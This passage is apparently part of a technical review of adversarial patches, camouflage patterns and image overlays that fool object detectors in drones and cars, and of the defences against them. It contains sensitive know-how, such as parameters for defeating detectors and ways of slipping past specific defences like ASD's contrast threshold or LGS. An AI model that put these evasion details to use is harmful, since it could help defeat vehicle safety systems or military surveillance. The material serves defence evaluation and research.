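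Du and colleagues' patterns worked from greater heights, but the cameras and patches differed, and Du's team had trained on photographs of the site. The jeep test was also hard to interpret because two of the detectors were not designed for desert scenes. One of them often labelled the jeep a building even without a patch.

RAND's Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from distant aircraft would take patches the size of football fields, too large for moving vehicles. They add that even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video, often enough for a clever algorithm to follow the vehicle. Whether it could depends on the tracker, since the one Jia and colleagues describe would ignore isolated detections. A tracker that accepted them would also follow more false alarms.

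The RAND team also measured how much secrecy helps, using a small image classifier with an accuracy of 73%. An attack made with full knowledge of the model cut this to 8%, and an attack made without the model's design or training data still cut it to 18%. Secrecy may therefore protect a model less than one would hope, although this attack could change every pixel of the image, which paint on a vehicle cannot do.

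### Infrared and radar

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tests an attack at much longer ranges. It uses recordings of nine military vehicles, including a T-72 tank, at 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The attack adds a nearly invisible overlay to every video frame, changing brightness by at most 8 of 255 steps. Whoever is hiding the vehicles would have to break into the camera or its data stream, so this is closer to sabotaging the drone than to camouflage.

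An overlay trained only on daytime infrared video from 1,500 metres lowered YOLOv3's average mAP at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Shuffling the overlay's pixels weakened the effect, leaving mAP at 0.46. The abstract reports a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the median of the values in the paper's table is 90%.

The attack's effect depended heavily on the sensor. Overlays trained on two vehicles lowered mAP for the other seven by 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in night-time infrared and 75% in visible light. When van Lier and colleagues applied the daytime infrared overlay to visible-light video, it lowered mAP by only 29%, and the visible-light overlay lowered it by 7% in daytime infrared. They had trained a separate detector for each kind of video, so these tests changed the model as well as the sensor. A searcher who can switch between cameras would benefit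 from both changes.

For radar, the RAND team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return a strong echo. The images came from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes recorded along the sensor's flight path into one picture. Reflectors placed on the vehicles lowered mAP from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its mAP was 56%. The team considers reflectors a poor choice anyway, because bright spots attract attention.

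### Camouflage for soldiers

Camouflage that hides people from drones must also work when clothing folds and bodies move. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to design a pattern for a shirt and trousers, and rendered it on a moving digital person under different lighting. One part of the loss reduces the overlap between the person and any confident "person" box. Another keeps the colours close to military ones such as jungle green and desert yellow.

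The training views came from all sides but only from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. Within that range, a drone 100 metres away would be at most 32 metres higher than the person, so the design is not really meant for a camera looking straight down.

VFACamou's pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN hid the digital person from that detector in 93% of cases, from YOLOv8 in 66% and from YOLOv3 in 40%. The figures for UV-Attack, a 2025 method, were 43%, 37% and 12%. When both patterns were optimised on YOLOv8, UV-Attack did better on five of the eight detectors, although the paper says VFACamou beat all earlier methods throughout.

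Yan and colleagues also printed the clothes and filmed someone wearing them from a drone. They chart success rates for five detectors but don't describe a comparison with ordinary clothes or camouflage. They claim in the abstract that the pattern makes people less likely to notice the wearer, but they report no test with human observers. They measured only how similar the pattern's colours are to the surroundings (75%, or 64% without the colour and pattern terms).

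*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) bases its patterns on the look of existing camouflage. Each pattern has 256 points with colours from a fixed palette, and every pixel takes mainly the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular shapes like those in the "splinter" camouflage some armies have used. The optimiser only moves the points, so it adjusts 512 coordinates instead of the 196,608 colour values in a free pattern of the same size.

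If each pixel simply copied its nearest point, a tiny movement would usually change nothing and there would be no gradient. The method therefore gives point i a weight of

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ / τ)

where dᵢ is its distance from the pixel and τ is 0.001. If the two nearest points are at distances of 0.100 and 0.102, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Colours mix only near the borders, which is enough to show the optimiser which way to move them.

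The comparison patterns had the same colours but randomly placed points, so the difference is due to the optimisation alone. The table gives the range of AP50–95 for five palettes.

| Test | Random points | Optimised points |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto people in photographs | 0.45 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Clothing of computer-generated people | 0.59–0.70 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Same people, new backgrounds | 0.86–0.89 | 0.38–0.51 |

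Covering a person's clothes with the patterns made the attack much stronger than pasting a patch onto the person. The patterns were computed on one YOLOv10 model, but they also lowered average precision (AP) by a mean of 0.37 across models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12.

Repainting an optimised pattern in another palette removed almost all of its effect, and changing a single colour could raise the detector's AP by as much as 0.17. An army therefore couldn't compute one woodland pattern and recolour it for the desert. Fading, dirt or printing might also weaken the pattern, since Shrestha and colleagues found that printing shifted colours considerably. The patterns were tested only digitally, with printing and human observers left to later work.

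### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian KamAZ and Ural trucks painted in black and white stripes. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) compares the stripes to the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. Ukraine was using drones, including the American-made Hornet, against trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. A later picture showed a truck with black and white swirls, according to RFE/RL.

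Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that such patterns would "certainly have an effect" if they were missing from the drone's training images. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint puts the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble what the model learned from. He expected any one design to work only briefly.

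Ukrainian experts cited by UNIAN said that dazzle paint was meant to mislead optical rangefinders and makes practically no sense against machine vision. But the paint's original purpose doesn't show that it fails against machine vision, and De Cubber and Humphreys's explanation doesn't depend on rangefinders.

Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, raised the stronger objection. It argued that the stripes would make little difference once a human operator had spotted a truck, and that an operator with a thermal camera might not see them. Thermal cameras record heat rather than colour, although black and white paint can warm differently in sunlight.

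Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. Its spokesman declined to give specifics.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone optimised the stripes to fool a detector. The closest measured comparison is the random blocks in Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' study, which hid 3% or 20% of vehicles depending on the renderer, but the stripes' effect on Ukrainian drones could be larger or smaller. None of the reports gives detection rates for striped and plain trucks, and neither does the July 2026 summary from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*.

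Whether stripes work also depends on what the software does during an attack. RFE/RL describes a sequence in which the operator selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. Stripes might stop the AI from flagging a truck. But once the operator has selected the truck, software that only tracks that part of the image doesn't have to recognise it as a truck, and the stripes' strong contrast might even make tracking easier.

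The evidence has the same gap in an earlier case, when Russia laid tyres on the wings of bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Libertad Digital presents her remark as confirmation that the tyres confused Ukrainian missiles, but she does not say that in the words RFE/RL quotes.

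### Retraining

Humphreys said that a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern, so the classifier would need new images. The side searching for the vehicles may not have to wait for photographs, because it could render stripes and swirls onto digital trucks, much as researchers do to compute camouflage, and train on many designs at once.

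The RAND team says that updating a model against one known trick is often trivial. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that software updates take hours. The time needed to notice the problem is harder to predict. A missed truck triggers no alert, so noticing depends on luck and on how often someone checks the results.

This makes zebra stripes one of the easier disguises to counter. Pictures of them appeared on social media within days, but a Voronoi pattern in ordinary woodland colours could go unnoticed for much longer.

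Retraining can also make the detector less selective. De Cubber warned that a model trained on military buses shouldn't classify school buses as military too. This is a practical risk because, according to RFE/RL, civilian and military vehicles share the roads where the drones look for targets. If the model learns to treat trucks in any paint as targets, it has fewer cues to tell an army truck from a civilian one.

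### What human confirmation catches

Humphreys said a person can easily see through the stripes. But in the systems that Adhikari and colleagues and the RAND team describe, software searches the images and people review only what it reports, so nobody reviews an object that the software misses.

Suppose 50 military and 950 civilian vehicles use a road in a day. All the rates behind this table are invented.

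| Situation | Military vehicles flagged | Military vehicles never shown | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 45 | 5 | 19 |
| New camouflage | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| New camouflage, lower threshold | 45 | 5 | 57 |

Human review can't recover the 25 vehicles in the second row. Lowering the threshold recovers most of them but triples the number of civilian vehicles that reviewers have to reject. If they wrongly approve 5% of those, the expected number of mistaken approvals rises from about one to about three.

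An operator watching the live video can spot a truck without the software. Radionavigation Lab says remote operators still fly the drones, and Brave1 says a human always authorises a strike. But the lab also expects AI to take over more of the work as the number of drones grows, and RFE/RL reports that the Hornet's design could let one person oversee several drones. The search depends more on the detector when each person handles more drones.

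### Decoys and wrong labels

The side hiding its targets can also create false ones. The RAND team points out that many false detections would take up so much of the reviewers' time that the searching side would have to ignore its AI, but the team left decoys to later research. A decoy doesn't need an optimised pattern. Russia, for example, has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to attract missiles.

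A wrong label seems harder to produce than a missed detection here too, although Adhikari and colleagues cite patches that made an image classifier label a naval vessel as civilian. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printable hull patterns for uncrewed boats against detectors. Patterns designed with full knowledge of the model hid 6 of 33 boats from a small YOLO model and 8 of 35 from a large one, but didn't make either model report a fishing or recreational boat. A hidden boat also left a radar track without a matching camera detection, which the paper's proposed check would flag.

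None of these experiments tested the most dangerous error, in which a pattern makes a detector report an ambulance or a school bus as a military vehicle. The law of war covers the decision to strike, though it doesn't mention detectors. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it isn't. If they are in doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, is in military use, they must presume it is not (Article 52).

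A detector's label therefore doesn't satisfy the duty to verify. A commander who knows that the enemy manipulates detectors arguably has more reason to doubt the label.

Article 37 allows camouflage and decoys as ruses of war but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning civilian status. Striped paint is plainly a ruse. A pattern that makes software report an armed vehicle as a bus is harder to classify, because a person would still see an armed vehicle and the treaty doesn't specify whether deceiving a machine counts as feigning civilian status. Marking a civilian vehicle so that the enemy's software reports it as military would be hard to reconcile with the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

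The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for testing against adversaries who adapt. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each target.

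## Defences and how they hold up

A developer can defend a detector by training it on attacked images, by cleaning each image before detection, or by varying the detector or the camera's position while the system runs. A few defences come with a mathematical proof. Other protections lie outside the detector. A system can check the camera's detections against lidar, some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, and an army can retrain its model on a new paint scheme.

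How well a defence performs in tests depends heavily on whether the attacker knew about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the pattern with knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested their wavelet-based defence on Faster R-CNN against attacks made with and without this knowledge. The defended detector had an AP50 of 83.75% against a person patch computed for the undefended model, but only 58.78% against one computed to beat the defence.

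### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds an attacker to the ordinary search for weights with a low loss:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here f is the detector with weights θ, L is the loss, x is a photograph with correct boxes y, δ is a change to the photograph within set limits, and E is the average over the training images. For each batch, the software first changes the images to raise the loss (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images (the outer minimum). The detector mainly learns to withstand the kinds of change that the limits on δ allow.

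Most adversarial training allows tiny changes to every pixel, which is a poor model of a printed patch. PBCAT, the 2025 method of Li and colleagues, combines such changes with patches:

1. For each object, the software decides at random, with a probability of 50%, whether to add a patch. It picks a random position near the centre of the box, because the detector could otherwise learn to locate the box from the patch.
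2. The patch is a square whose side is 0.28 times the box's diagonal. On a pedestrian's box of 60 by 180 pixels, that is 54 pixels.
3. The software divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to changes. In the example, these cover about 13% of the box.
4. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64 of 255 brightness steps, and every pixel in the image by up to 4.

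One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for both the image and the weights, so the two updates share most of their computation. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with whole-image changes alone. The finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The table gives AP50 for people when the attacker knew the defended model completely. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are the clothing patterns described earlier, here worn by computer-generated people.

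| Training of Faster R-CNN | No attack | Person patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered the score on clean photographs by less than one point, and it helped against clothing patterns that had not appeared in training. Two of the paper's other tables give 63.3 instead of 60.2 for AdvTexture.

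Combining square patches with whole-image changes in training matters more than the patches themselves. Training with patches alone left AP50 at 35.4 under the person patch, slightly below the undefended model, and below 2 under both clothing attacks. Adding whole-image changes raised AP50 under the person patch to 72.8, but the clothing results (24.9 and 19.5) were still worse than with whole-image changes alone. The combined method did better than whole-image changes alone on the clothing attacks only once the software selected the sensitive squares.

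The gains also varied by detector. With PBCAT, the one-stage detector FCOS reached an AP50 of 55.1 under AdvTexture, while the transformer DN-DETR reached only 16.8. Against the person patch, FCOS improved only from 53.9 to 58.0.

Li and colleagues did not train a YOLO model because their method needs a feature extractor already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and none was available for YOLO's own networks. Zhang and colleagues later applied the simpler whole-image training to YOLOv8 after replacing its feature extractor. The resulting model's AP50 on clean photographs was only 66.25, compared with 95.96 for Faster R-CNN. This is a serious obstacle because developers use YOLO so widely.

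### Finding a patch and removing it

A patch-removal defence looks for a suspicious region, covers or fills it, and passes the edited image to an unchanged detector. LGS looks for sharp changes in brightness, while Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, where pixels are unusually disordered. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches.

Blanking out an adversarial patch can work when the patch is small. If the software blanks out a 40-centimetre board in front of a pedestrian, the head, arms and legs remain visible, and the detector may still recognise a person.

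Full-surface camouflage removes both conditions that patch removal needs to succeed. The pattern no longer stands out as a square against ordinary clothes, so a network trained to outline patches may find nothing. If the software does find the whole pattern, blanking it out also deletes most of the person. AdvCaT also resembles ordinary camouflage clothing, so software that removed everything like it would erase real soldiers and hunters too.

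Li and colleagues tested ten defences of this and related kinds against attacks that used knowledge of each defence. Under the person patch, the detector's AP50 was 64.4 with Jedi and 57.1 with SAC, compared with 37.3 without a defence. Under the two clothing attacks, AP50 did not exceed 6.0 with any of the ten.

Coverage explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues also tested the defences on videos of people in printed AdvTexture clothes designed for an undefended Faster R-CNN. Jedi raised AP50 from 0.23 to 80.36, and SAC raised it to 60.80. In their digital tests with an informed attacker, Jedi scored 2.30 and SAC 0.25. Printing probably weakened the pattern, but the undefended detector still missed nearly everyone in the videos, so most of the difference must come from the attacker's knowledge.

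### Regenerating the picture

A defence that removes the wrong region can hide a real object. DisPatch, a 2025 defence by Ma and colleagues, replaces suspicious regions with plausible content. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can fill gaps in a picture based on their surroundings.

The software lays a 32 × 32 checkerboard over the image. The generator fills in the white squares using the black ones as context, then does the reverse, and the software combines the two results into a fully regenerated picture. The software measures how much each pixel changed and sorts the pixels into those that changed a lot and those that changed little. It treats the first group as part of a patch, because the generator was trained on ordinary photographs and is unlikely to reproduce an adversarial pattern. It then replaces only those pixels with their regenerated values.

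The sorting always produces two groups, even when there is no patch, so a clean image also loses some original pixels. The effect on detection was small. Across three detectors, mAP50 on clean images rose from 0.939 to 0.951, while average recall fell from 0.718 to 0.705.

DisPatch raised mAP50 under attack from 0.686 to 0.893, while PAD, the best older defence tested, reached 0.872. The attacker did not know about the defence in this comparison. The tests also included AdvTexture, but only as a patch whose height was a quarter of the box's diagonal. On the 60-by-180-pixel pedestrian, that patch would cover about a fifth of the box, so the result is little evidence of how DisPatch would perform against a full set of clothes.

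DisPatch was less effective against attacks that create false objects. On a set of real photographs with printed patches, it reduced the success rate of untargeted appearing attacks from 42.4% to 24.8%. The attacker again did not know about the defence.

Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive test on YOLOv3. They added a penalty to the attack's loss for any difference between the patch and its regenerated version, and tried three weights for it. The defended detector's mAP50 stayed between 0.904 and 0.908 against the person patch. But even the smallest weight, 0.5, weakened the patch so much that the undefended detector's mAP50 rose from 0.498 to 0.761. They conclude that evading the defence and fooling the detector are largely conflicting aims.

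That may be true, but the test doesn't establish it, because a smaller weight on the added term might have left the patch both strong and hard to notice. The term is also stricter than the attacker needs, since a patch can survive the defence without looking identical after regeneration. A more direct attack would run the whole defence, apply the detector to its output, and optimise the patch for that result over many random regenerations.

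The defence took 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. A car at 30 mph covers 4.3 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues recommend the defence for recorded surveillance video rather than for driving.

### Separating a pattern by scale

Zhang and colleagues' defence, called ASD, looks for strong contrast at several scales. It converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. For a block with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it calculates

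- (b + d − a − c) / 2, the contrast between left and right,
- (c + d − a − b) / 2, the contrast between top and bottom, and
- (a + d − b − c) / 2, the contrast between the diagonals.

The software applies the simplest form of discrete wavelet transform to each 2-by-2 block of pixels. The block's strength is the square root of the sum of the squares of the transform's detail coefficients, which measure how brightness varies within the block. A block of plain cloth with brightness 0.50 and 0.52 in each row has a strength of 0.02, and a checkerboard of 0.9 and 0.1 has a strength of 0.8. The software repeats the calculation on blocks 4 and 8 pixels wide, averages each strength with its neighbours, and blurs every region where the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.17 at the finest scale and doubles at each coarser one.

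Blurring keeps a person's overall shape and colour, so this defence can act on a full set of patterned clothes without erasing the wearer. With coarse blocks, though, the filter can misclassify a small, distant person's outline as a pattern. The software therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, ranging from unfiltered to filtered at all three scales, and merges the resulting boxes. This raised processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

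An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. A checkerboard of 0.58 and 0.42 has a strength of 0.16 and escapes the blur. Patches restricted to such low contrast caused the fall to 58.78% mentioned above. To close this gap, Zhang and colleagues combined the filter with a detector that had undergone whole-image adversarial training, which makes it more resistant to faint patterns. The attacker again knew the full defence in these results for Faster R-CNN:

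| Defence | No attack | Person patch | T-shirt patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training only | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Both | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

These are among the strongest results against informed attackers. The team shares members with PBCAT's and used similar tests. The combination did better than PBCAT against the person patch and AdvTexture, and about as well against AdvCaT. The team did not try the filter on a detector trained with PBCAT, an obvious next step.

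In their theoretical argument for the combination, Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change to the pixels produces only small wavelet values. They then rely on the reverse, that small wavelet values mean a small change, which doesn't follow. An evenly grey panel on a black coat changes the brightness a great deal, yet all its wavelet values are zero except at the edges. An attack built from large, smooth areas of colour might therefore get past both parts of the defence. The low-contrast patch came closer to this kind of attack, but the combined defence still scored 92.71 against it.

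The lead over previous defences was also smaller on YOLOv8 than the paper claims. The paper reports an average AP50 of 57.81 and a lead of 10.15 points, but that lead is over adversarial training alone. In the same table, LGS with adversarial training averages 53.14, so the lead is 4.67 points.

### Guarantees for a single patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular object, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The proof covers only objects that pass a check, so the useful figure is the share of objects that pass for a given patch size.

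DetectorGuard (2021), by Xiang and Mittal, runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where the image contains objects of any kind. The second network has small receptive fields, so a patch can affect only some of its outputs. DetectorGuard raises an alert if the second network finds an object where the ordinary detector has no box.

In the earlier example with a 13 × 13 grid and small receptive fields, a patch 100 pixels wide could affect at most 25 cells. If a bus covers 60 cells, at least 35 would still indicate an object, which may be enough for an alert. A pedestrian who covers 12 cells could lose all of them to a patch on the body, but none to a patch far away. Xiang and Mittal therefore certify objects separately for patches on the object, close to it and far from it.

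If an attacker uses one patch to hide an object, the system is guaranteed to either detect part of the object or raise an alert. The guarantee does not cover wrong labels or false objects. The loss in clean accuracy was below 1%, because the ordinary detector still supplies all the boxes. An alert doesn't identify the object, and a car would still need a safe way to respond to it.

ObjectSeeker (2023), from the same research group, tries to recover the object itself. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, blanks out everything on one side of a line, and runs the detector on what remains. It repeats this for both sides of every line and adds any new objects it finds to the ordinary results. It doesn't have to locate the patch, because some of the blanked-out areas will cover the patch completely.

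Suppose a pedestrian extends from 100 to 340 pixels below the top of the image, and horizontal lines cross the image every 50 pixels. The attacker has one patch 40 pixels high.

| Patch position | Mask that removes it | What remains of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, 150–190 | everything above 200 | waist and legs, 140 pixels |
| Waist, 205–245 | everything above 250 | legs, 90 pixels |
| Waist, 205–245 | everything below 200 | head and chest, 100 pixels |
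| Knees, 270–310 | everything below 250 | head to waist, 150 pixels |
| On a wall beside the person | one side of a vertical line between them | the whole person |

To certify a pedestrian, the developer checks every possible patch position on the clean image. For each position, at least one mask must cover the patch completely and leave enough of the person visible for the detector to recognise. Because that mask removes all the patch's pixels, the result holds for any pattern. If the patch is at the waist and the detector can't recognise the person from either half of the body, the pedestrian isn't certified. The certified share is the percentage of pedestrians who pass at every position.

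A larger patch requires larger masks, which lowers that share. A second patch is worse. If one patch is on a person's head and the other is on the feet, no single mask can cover both and leave part of the person visible. With 30 lines in each direction, the detector processes 120 masked images to handle one patch. Handling two patches with pairs of masks would take about 7,100.

Test results conflict on how well ObjectSeeker performs outside its guarantee. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the image, Faster R-CNN's mAP50 was 0.184 with ObjectSeeker and 0.510 with no defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a second patch made little difference, with the same detector's AP50 at 71.45 for one patch and 71.03 for two. The attacks and datasets differed, but a defence that only adds boxes shouldn't lower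 recall, which fell from 0.546 to 0.152 in the first study, so ObjectSeeker's settings there probably weren't comparable.

### Changing the detector or the view

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can spend unlimited time optimising an attack against it. AdROD, a 2026 defence by Wu and colleagues, uses random numbers to generate slightly different detectors while the vehicle is driving, so the attacker has no fixed detector to optimise against.

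A network that generated all the weights of a detector would be far larger than the detector itself. AdROD instead keeps the original weights Θ and generates a small correction:

Θ′ = Θ + B · A

For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, B has 256 × 4 values and A has 4 × 256, so the generator produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. Each new detector also applies its own random transformation to the image, because Wu and colleagues found that varied weights alone did not stop camera attacks. They trained the system only on ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on examples of known patches.

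In the continuous version, ten such detectors process every frame. If a patch fooled each of them 80% of the time and their errors were independent, it would fool all ten in only 11% of frames. The detectors share most of their weights, so the real figure must be higher. Accepting every box that any of the ten reports would also let in their false alarms. AdROD uses disagreement between the detectors to tell false alarms from attacked objects, whose objectness varies more between detectors.

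Running ten detectors cut the speed on a vehicle computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. An on-demand version therefore runs only the original detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears, then starts the others. This suits a patch like the one on the private road, which had no effect beyond 12 metres. If a pattern hid a stop sign from the first frame, the system would never track the sign, so the other detectors would not start.

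Keeping the random numbers secret protects less than a secret key would, because an attacker who knows the rest of the system can generate thousands of similar detectors and compute a patch that works on most of them. The defence therefore has to make such a patch hard to find. Wu and colleagues report that AdROD outperformed five other defences and that a simulated vehicle stopped safely at a stop sign with patches on it. They considered both an informed attacker and one who ignored the defence, but their summary doesn't give separate results for each.

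A system can also move the camera. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches from different angles with an iPhone. With patch-removal defences in place, AP was 30% to 50% lower within 30 degrees of the front than at other angles. If a detection result is in doubt, a drone could fly around the target to view it from another angle. From 100 metres away, it would have to move 58 metres sideways to change its angle by 30 degrees.

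This evidence is indirect, because nobody in that test moved the camera in response to a suspicion. A car on a road has little freedom to do so, although its viewing angle changes somewhat as it drives. Camouflage designed for all sides leaves no obviously better view, though the simulated textures described earlier did not keep a car hidden as the camera moved around it. Movement can also help the attacker, as it did with the umbrellas that lured drones closer.

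### Eleven defences under the same conditions

Developers usually test their defences on patches they chose themselves. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences using 94 patches, which they computed with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors and pasted into 94,000 images. In the main comparison, the attacker knew the detector but not the defence. The table gives the AP50 for detecting people, averaged over all detectors, and the lowest AP50 for any combination of detector and attack. The two certified defences were tested separately.

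| Defence | Average | Lowest | When the attacker knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | more affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | affected |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | bypassed by smoother patches |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | affected |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | relatively robust |
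| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | relatively robust |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | less affected than NutNet |

The last column describes the adaptive results in words because Zheng and colleagues chart them without numbers. They attribute the differences to how each defence works. An attacker can get past LGS by making a patch smoother, without weakening the patch much. Jedi detects disorder and Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the network, and a patch that lacks these properties is usually weak.

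PAD's resistance is harder to interpret because computing gradients through its large segmentation model is difficult, so the attacker may have lacked the gradient information needed to improve the patch. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences which obstruct gradients give a false sense of security, because a better attack can often get around them. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video, and it sometimes mistook people for patches in the photographs of printed patches.

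NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet was better at preventing successful attacks, so accuracy at finding patches is a poor measure of how well a defence helps detectors find people. Patches resembling ordinary pictures were weak even without a defence, although the benchmark reports that they "bypass" the defences because most defences raised AP only slightly against them. Under one of these patches, the undefended detectors averaged 73.48 AP, and NutNet raised that to 80.50. Under a conventional patch, NutNet raised AP by more, but only to 68.03.

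Retraining three of the defences on the new collection of patches raised their AP by 15 points on average. Against one unfamiliar patch, SAC's AP rose from 4.17 to 71.29, while Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.29 to 22.36. The attacker did not respond to the retraining in either case.

The separate test put one to three patches in each image. With one patch, YOLOv3 scored 68.50 when defended by DetectorGuard, 69.16 by ObjectSeeker and 87.42 by NutNet. These scores measure performance against one attack, not the share of objects that the proofs cover. A better patch could lower NutNet's score, but it wouldn't change which objects are certified.

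### How to test a defence

A fair test of a defence starts by attacking the complete system, including any filter in front of the detector. Some filters have steps without a usable gradient, such as blanking out a region. A common workaround is to run the filter normally on the forward pass, but compute the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker should average the gradient over many runs, as for random lighting or camera angles.

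Testing a defence against one adaptive attack isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues tested their filter without adversarial training against three, AP50 was 71.68, 71.85 and 58.78. The first two results alone would have overestimated the filter's performance by 13 points. When they added adversarial training, the low-contrast attack went from strongest to weakest. The tester should also vary the weight the attack gives to avoiding detection, because too high a weight produces a harmless patch and makes the defence look strong.

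Testing a defence against an attack that ought to succeed helps show whether the attack was optimised properly. If the patch is enlarged until it covers the whole person and the defended detector still scores well, the optimisation has probably failed. Clothing patterns are a useful test for the same reason, since many defences that held up against a small patch collapsed against AdvTexture. As in tests of attacks, a plain patch of the same size should serve as a control.

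Results against uninformed attackers are still useful, because a realistic attacker may print a published pattern or be unable to learn which defence a car uses. But these results should be labelled as such and reported with the defence's false alarms and delay. A defence for a vehicle also needs a closed-loop test like those for stop-sign attacks, because a filter that restores the detection one second too late could score well on AP and still let the car run the sign.
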